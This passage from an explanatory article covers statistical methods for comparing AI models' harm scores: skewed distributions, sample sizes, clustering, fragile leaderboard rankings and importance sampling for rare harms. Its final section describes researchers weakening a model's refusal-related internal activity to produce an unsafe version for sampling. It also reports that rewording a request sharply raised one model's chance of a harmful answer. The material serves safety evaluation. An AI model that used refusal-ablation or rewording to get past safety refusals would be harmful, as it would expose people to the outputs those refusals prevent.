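A common way to deal with skewed scores is to compare the averages of their logarithms with a t-test, which divides the difference between the averages by its standard error. Another is a rank test, such as the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, which pools the scores, sorts them and checks whether one model's scores tend to rank higher. Both methods reduce the influence of extreme scores, but those scores may be most of what an evaluator comparing average harm wants to measure.

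Suppose model H has μ = 0 and σ = 2, and model J has μ = 0.5 and σ = 1.

| | Model H | Model J |
|---|---|---|
| Median harm | 1.00 | 1.65 |
| Mean harm | 7.39 | 2.72 |
| Share of random pairs in which this model's output scores higher | 41% | 59% |

H does 2.7 times as much harm per output on average, but J has the higher median and scores as more harmful in most pairwise comparisons. With 200 outputs from each model, a t-test on the log scores would find J significantly more harmful about 88% of the time, and larger samples would raise that percentage. The test is correct about the medians, but its result doesn't show which model does more total harm.

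Parkin (1993), in *Evaluation of Statistical Methods for Determining Differences between Samples from Lognormal Populations*, simulated soil data with 4 to 100 values per sample. The t-test on logs and the rank test detected differences in medians, while the t-test on the original values detected differences in means.

Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, shows how far a rank test can go wrong when only the spread differs. The simulations compared pairs of skewed distributions that had the same mean but standard deviations 10% apart. With 1,000 values per group and a skewness of 3, the share of tests that found a significant difference was:

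| | Rank test | t-test on the original values |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma distributions | 99% | 5.1% |
| Lognormal distributions | 28% | 4.9% |

The very high figure applies to gamma distributions, another family of skewed curves for positive values. The lognormal figure is much lower, but at 28% it is still far above the 5% that a test of means should give. The rank test's figure also rose with sample size, from about 5% with ten values per group to 54% with 1,000, averaged over all the lognormal cases that Fagerland simulated.

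The t-test did well here because samples of equal size from similarly skewed distributions have errors that largely cancel in the difference. This somewhat reassures evaluators who compare raw averages from equal-sized samples, but Fagerland tested skewness only up to 4. A lognormal distribution has a skewness of 6.2 at σ = 1 and 414 at σ = 2.

Log-scale and rank tests are still useful when the two models' scores have the same spread on the log scale, because a model with twice the median then also has twice the mean. They can also show that two sets of scores come from different distributions, but the evaluator then has to compare the spreads before concluding which model does more harm.

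#### Testing lognormal means directly

*Inferences on the means of lognormal distributions using generalized p-values* (Krishnamoorthy and Mathew, 2003) compares the means of two lognormal distributions by simulation. In each of thousands of rounds, a computer generates values of μ and σ that are compatible with each group's data and calculates the mean they imply for that group. The share of rounds in which the first group's mean is not above the second's is the p-value, the usual measure of how easily chance could explain a result.

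Their example is an experiment on 52 clouds, half of which researchers had seeded to produce rain. A t-test on the logs gave p = 0.007, strong evidence that seeding raised the median rainfall. Their test of the means gave p = 0.078, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The second result doesn't contradict the first, because the estimated mean was still almost three times as high for the seeded clouds. Comparing the means also requires an estimate of each group's spread, which is quite uncertain with only 26 clouds per group.

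They also found that an older large-sample test of lognormal means is biased when the samples are unequal. They simulated two groups with the same mean and σ² = 10, one with 100 values and the other with 25. At a nominal 5% level, the test wrongly showed a higher mean for the larger sample 8.6% of the time and for the smaller sample 1.3% of the time. If harm scores were compared with this test, the more thoroughly tested model would more often be wrongly rated as worse. The simulation-based test's error rate stayed close to 5% in both directions.

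### Two checks on an existing ranking

An evaluator can check published scores for a sampling artifact without assuming a particular distribution. If one model has many more outputs than the other, the evaluator can repeatedly cut the larger sample to the size of the smaller one, as described earlier for the highest score, and see how often the gap would appear.

Suppose one model produced five harmful outputs in 5,000 and another produced none in 500. About 59% of random sets of 500 from the first model's outputs would contain no harmful ones, so the second model's zero could easily be due to its smaller sample. If the first model had produced 50 harmful outputs, only about one set in 200 would contain none, and sample size would no longer be a good explanation for the gap.

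The same procedure works for averages and CVaR, but it can't account for severe outputs that are missing from the larger sample too. The procedure works poorly when the samples are nearly the same size, because the random sets then overlap too much. For example, sets of 400 drawn from the same 500 outputs vary less than half as much as fresh samples of 400 would.

The other check is to drop the top few scores and rank the models again. Model B's average was more than five times A's, but nearly all of that gap depended on one output. Without each model's highest score, the averages are 1.13 and 1.08.

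#### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, applied a more general version of this check to rankings based on votes. Chatbot Arena and similar sites give each model a score θ, chosen so that the chance of model i beating model j is close to

1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ))).

Trying every possible set of votes to remove would take far too long, so the researchers used calculus to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking in full. The recalculation confirms any reversal found this way, but the method can miss some reversals.

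| Ranking (human judges) | Votes removed to change the top model | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the Chatbot Arena data, two versions of GPT-4 held the top places. The two removed votes were both losses by the second-placed version, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. That version had taken part in more comparisons than any other model, so a small sample does not explain why removing two votes mattered. The two leaders were almost tied, and losses to weak opponents lower a score more than ordinary losses do.

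MT-bench's ranking was much harder to overturn. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark's expert judges and 80 carefully written questions, but it also compares only six models, and a wider gap between the top two would have the same effect. Rankings by language-model judges were not consistently more or less fragile than rankings by people.

A ranking of average harm can depend on one output even when the two averages are far apart, as with models A and B. The check is also easier for averages and needs no calculus, because the worse-looking model's highest scores always contribute most to the gap.

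A ranking that fails this check can still be right. In the rubric example, dropping the three most severe outputs from each model would cut D's average harm from 32.5 to 2.6 and C's from 13.6 to 10.9, reversing their order. But D may still be the more dangerous model, because most of its measured harm comes from those three outputs. An evaluator who reported the trimmed ranking as the correct one would systematically favor models with rare, severe failures.

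The check is most useful for showing which outputs people should read. If the severe scores are judge errors, the gap disappears. If they are accurate, the evaluator usually needs new data to find out how often such outputs occur.

### Designing a new comparison

The evaluator should decide which measure to compare before collecting new outputs, because the order of A and B in the opening example depended on that choice. An evaluator who tests four measures at the 5% level and reports whichever differs most would have up to a 19% chance of a false finding if the measures were independent. The true figure is lower because all four use the same scores, but still above 5%.

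Sampling the same number of outputs from each model removes the advantage of the less tested model. It also makes the estimated gap more precise for the same total number of outputs. If both models' scores have the same spread, taking 505 outputs from each gives a standard error about a fifth as large as taking ten from one and 1,000 from the other.

Both models should also answer the same prompts. Some prompts provoke more harm from every model, and subtracting one model's score from the other's on each prompt cancels those shared effects. If the correlation between the two models' scores across prompts is 0.5, the comparison needs only half as many prompts as it would if the scores were uncorrelated. The evaluator has to analyze the paired differences, because treating the two sets of scores as unrelated loses this advantage.

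#### Repeated outputs from one prompt

Ten outputs from one prompt usually provide less information than one output from each of ten prompts, because a prompt that provokes one harmful output will often provoke more. If every prompt has m outputs and the correlation between outputs from the same prompt is ρ, a sample of n outputs is worth

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. For 50 prompts with ten outputs each and ρ = 0.8, the 500 outputs count as only about 61. Even an unlimited number of outputs from those 50 prompts would count as 62.5, while 500 separate prompts would count as the full 500.

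A standard interval that treats the 500 outputs as independent would be almost three times too narrow. The simplest remedy is to average the scores within each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 50 averages. The same applies to other repeated measurements, such as Anthropic's later comparison using Petri, where each model's 362 transcripts came from 181 scenarios and so count as between 181 and 362 independent ones.

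Bowyer and colleagues found that even intervals corrected for clustering were too narrow when the benchmark was small. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that explicitly described the clusters contained the true rate as often as they should at every sample size tested.

### How many outputs does a comparison need?

Statisticians plan a study around its power, the chance that it will detect a real difference of a given size. For 80% power to detect a doubling on the log scale, with a 5% false positive rate, each model needs

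n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (ln 2)²

independent scores. This gives 33 at σ = 1 and 131 at σ = 2. These numbers are low because the formula assumes that both models' scores are lognormal with the same spread. Dropping those assumptions raises the cost considerably:

| What the evaluator compares | Assumptions about the scores | Scores per model at σ = 1 | Scores per model at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
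| Average logarithms | Lognormal, with equal spreads | 33 | 131 |
| Means estimated with Cox's formula | Lognormal | about 49 | about 390 |
| Ordinary averages | Errors of the average are normal | about 67 | about 2,100 |

The last figure is a rough guide, because at σ = 2 the errors become approximately normal only above about 3,000 outputs. An evaluator who makes no assumption about the shape of the scores may need 16 times as many outputs as one who assumes equal lognormal spreads. Detecting a difference in the shape of the tails takes even more; Zhou's requirement was about 31,400 prompts.

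Yes-or-no harm rates require much larger samples. To detect a doubling from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 with 80% power, an evaluator needs about 23,500 outputs from each model. Detecting a doubling from 1 in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million from each. Both samples would be expected to contain around 24 harmful outputs from the safer model and 47 from the other, so power depends far more on the number of harmful outputs than on the total number of outputs.

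Ranking many models requires even more data. Twenty models form 190 pairs, and if all the models were identical, testing each pair at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences on average. Dividing the 5% by 190 keeps the chance of any false difference below 5%, but each model then needs about 2.6 times as many outputs for the same power.

#### When nothing harmful happens

If none of n independent outputs is harmful, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the model's harm rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 independent outputs with none harmful.

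Clustering raises this upper limit too. If 500 clean outputs carry only as much information as 61 independent ones, the limit is roughly 5% instead of 0.6%. It also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and only if the judge would have caught any harm.

### Separating prompts from models

An evaluator may want to estimate a model's harm on only the test's fixed prompts or on all similar prompts. Sampling each prompt more times can make the first estimate as precise as the evaluator likes, but it improves the second only up to a point. Whether ten outputs per prompt are wasteful therefore depends on which estimate the evaluator wants.

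Suppose an evaluator samples ten outputs for each of 50 prompts, and scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8. The usual standard error, which treats all 500 outputs as independent, is just over a third of the correct size for a claim about all similar prompts and more than twice the correct size for a claim about only those 50.

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication also known as AI 800-3, recommend generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the effects of AI models and questions together. In its simplest form, such a model assumes that

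ln(P/(1 − P)) = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question,

where P is the chance of a correct answer. It treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve that describes the wider set of possible questions. For a harm test, P would be the chance of a harmful output, and each prompt would have a tendency to provoke harm in place of a difficulty.

They tested the method on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, its estimates of the models' accuracy on similar questions were close to the simple averages and had narrower confidence intervals. According to NIST, intervals based on the simple average are valid for claims about similar questions but too wide for claims about the fixed benchmark.

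The method also shows how much results vary between questions and when a model repeats the same question. The AI models averaged about 83% on two sets of tasks, one about tables of data and one about logical arguments. Compared with the argument tasks, results on the table tasks varied less when a question was repeated but more from one question to the next. Repeating questions is therefore more worthwhile for the arguments than for the tables, where a limited budget is better spent on new questions.

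The narrower intervals depend on the assumed bell curve. That assumption is reasonable when models answer most questions correctly and each question has a mix of right and wrong answers. In a test of rare harms, most prompts would produce no harmful outputs from any model, so the data would provide little information about the part of the curve that contains the dangerous prompts. The lognormal baseline in the forecasting study by Jones and colleagues failed in a similar way when it extrapolated from ordinary prompts to the riskiest ones. NIST's published results concern accuracy, so they don't show how the method would perform on rare harms.

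### Making rare harms more common in the test

Ordinary sampling is very inefficient when nearly every output is harmless. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful output, 500 outputs have only about a 5% chance of including even one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses a method called importance sampling to estimate probabilities about that small from 500 outputs.

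The researchers first make an unsafe version of the model by weakening the pattern of internal activity associated with refusing requests. They sample outputs from the unsafe version and have a judge mark which are harmful. Each harmful output then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to write it:

estimated harm probability = average of (h × p/q),

where h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one, p is the probability of that exact text under the original model, and q is its probability under the unsafe version. An output that the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely to write counts as a thousandth of a harmful output. The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce everything that the original can.

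The researchers tested this on 313 harmful requests and five open-weight models. Estimates from 1,000 outputs per request generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all their tests, which also covered flattery and invented facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs to match ordinary sampling. Detecting a doubling of a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 takes 2.4 million outputs with ordinary sampling. If a 20-fold reduction held for such rare harms, the method would need about 120,000.

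The 10,000 ordinary samples can't confirm probabilities much below 1 in 10,000, and some of the study's estimates are far smaller, including one of about 5 in a trillion.

Importance sampling can also have the original problem, because the estimate is an average of very uneven weights, the kind Chatterjee and Diaconis studied. If the unsafe version rarely writes the harmful answers that the original model would give, most estimates will be too low and a few will be far too high. The researchers reduce this risk by mixing the two models' word choices, letting the original model finish some outputs, and choosing the combination that should give the steadiest estimates. Comparing two models requires an unsafe version of each, and if one version is a poorer match for its original, that model may look safer than it is.

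The study also shows that accurate estimates for a fixed list of prompts are not enough. The researchers had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more dangerous. For one request to Qwen2.5-7B, rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from 1 in 5,000 to 45%. An evaluator who measured only the original wording, however precisely, would have badly underestimated the risk from people who phrase the request differently.

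The method requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can use it on open-weight models but not on most commercial ones. A company could apply it to its own models before release. To detect a difference in very rare harms, evaluators without that access still need either millions of ordinary outputs or prompts that provoke the harm more often. Rates from such prompts don't directly measure how often the harm occurs in normal use.
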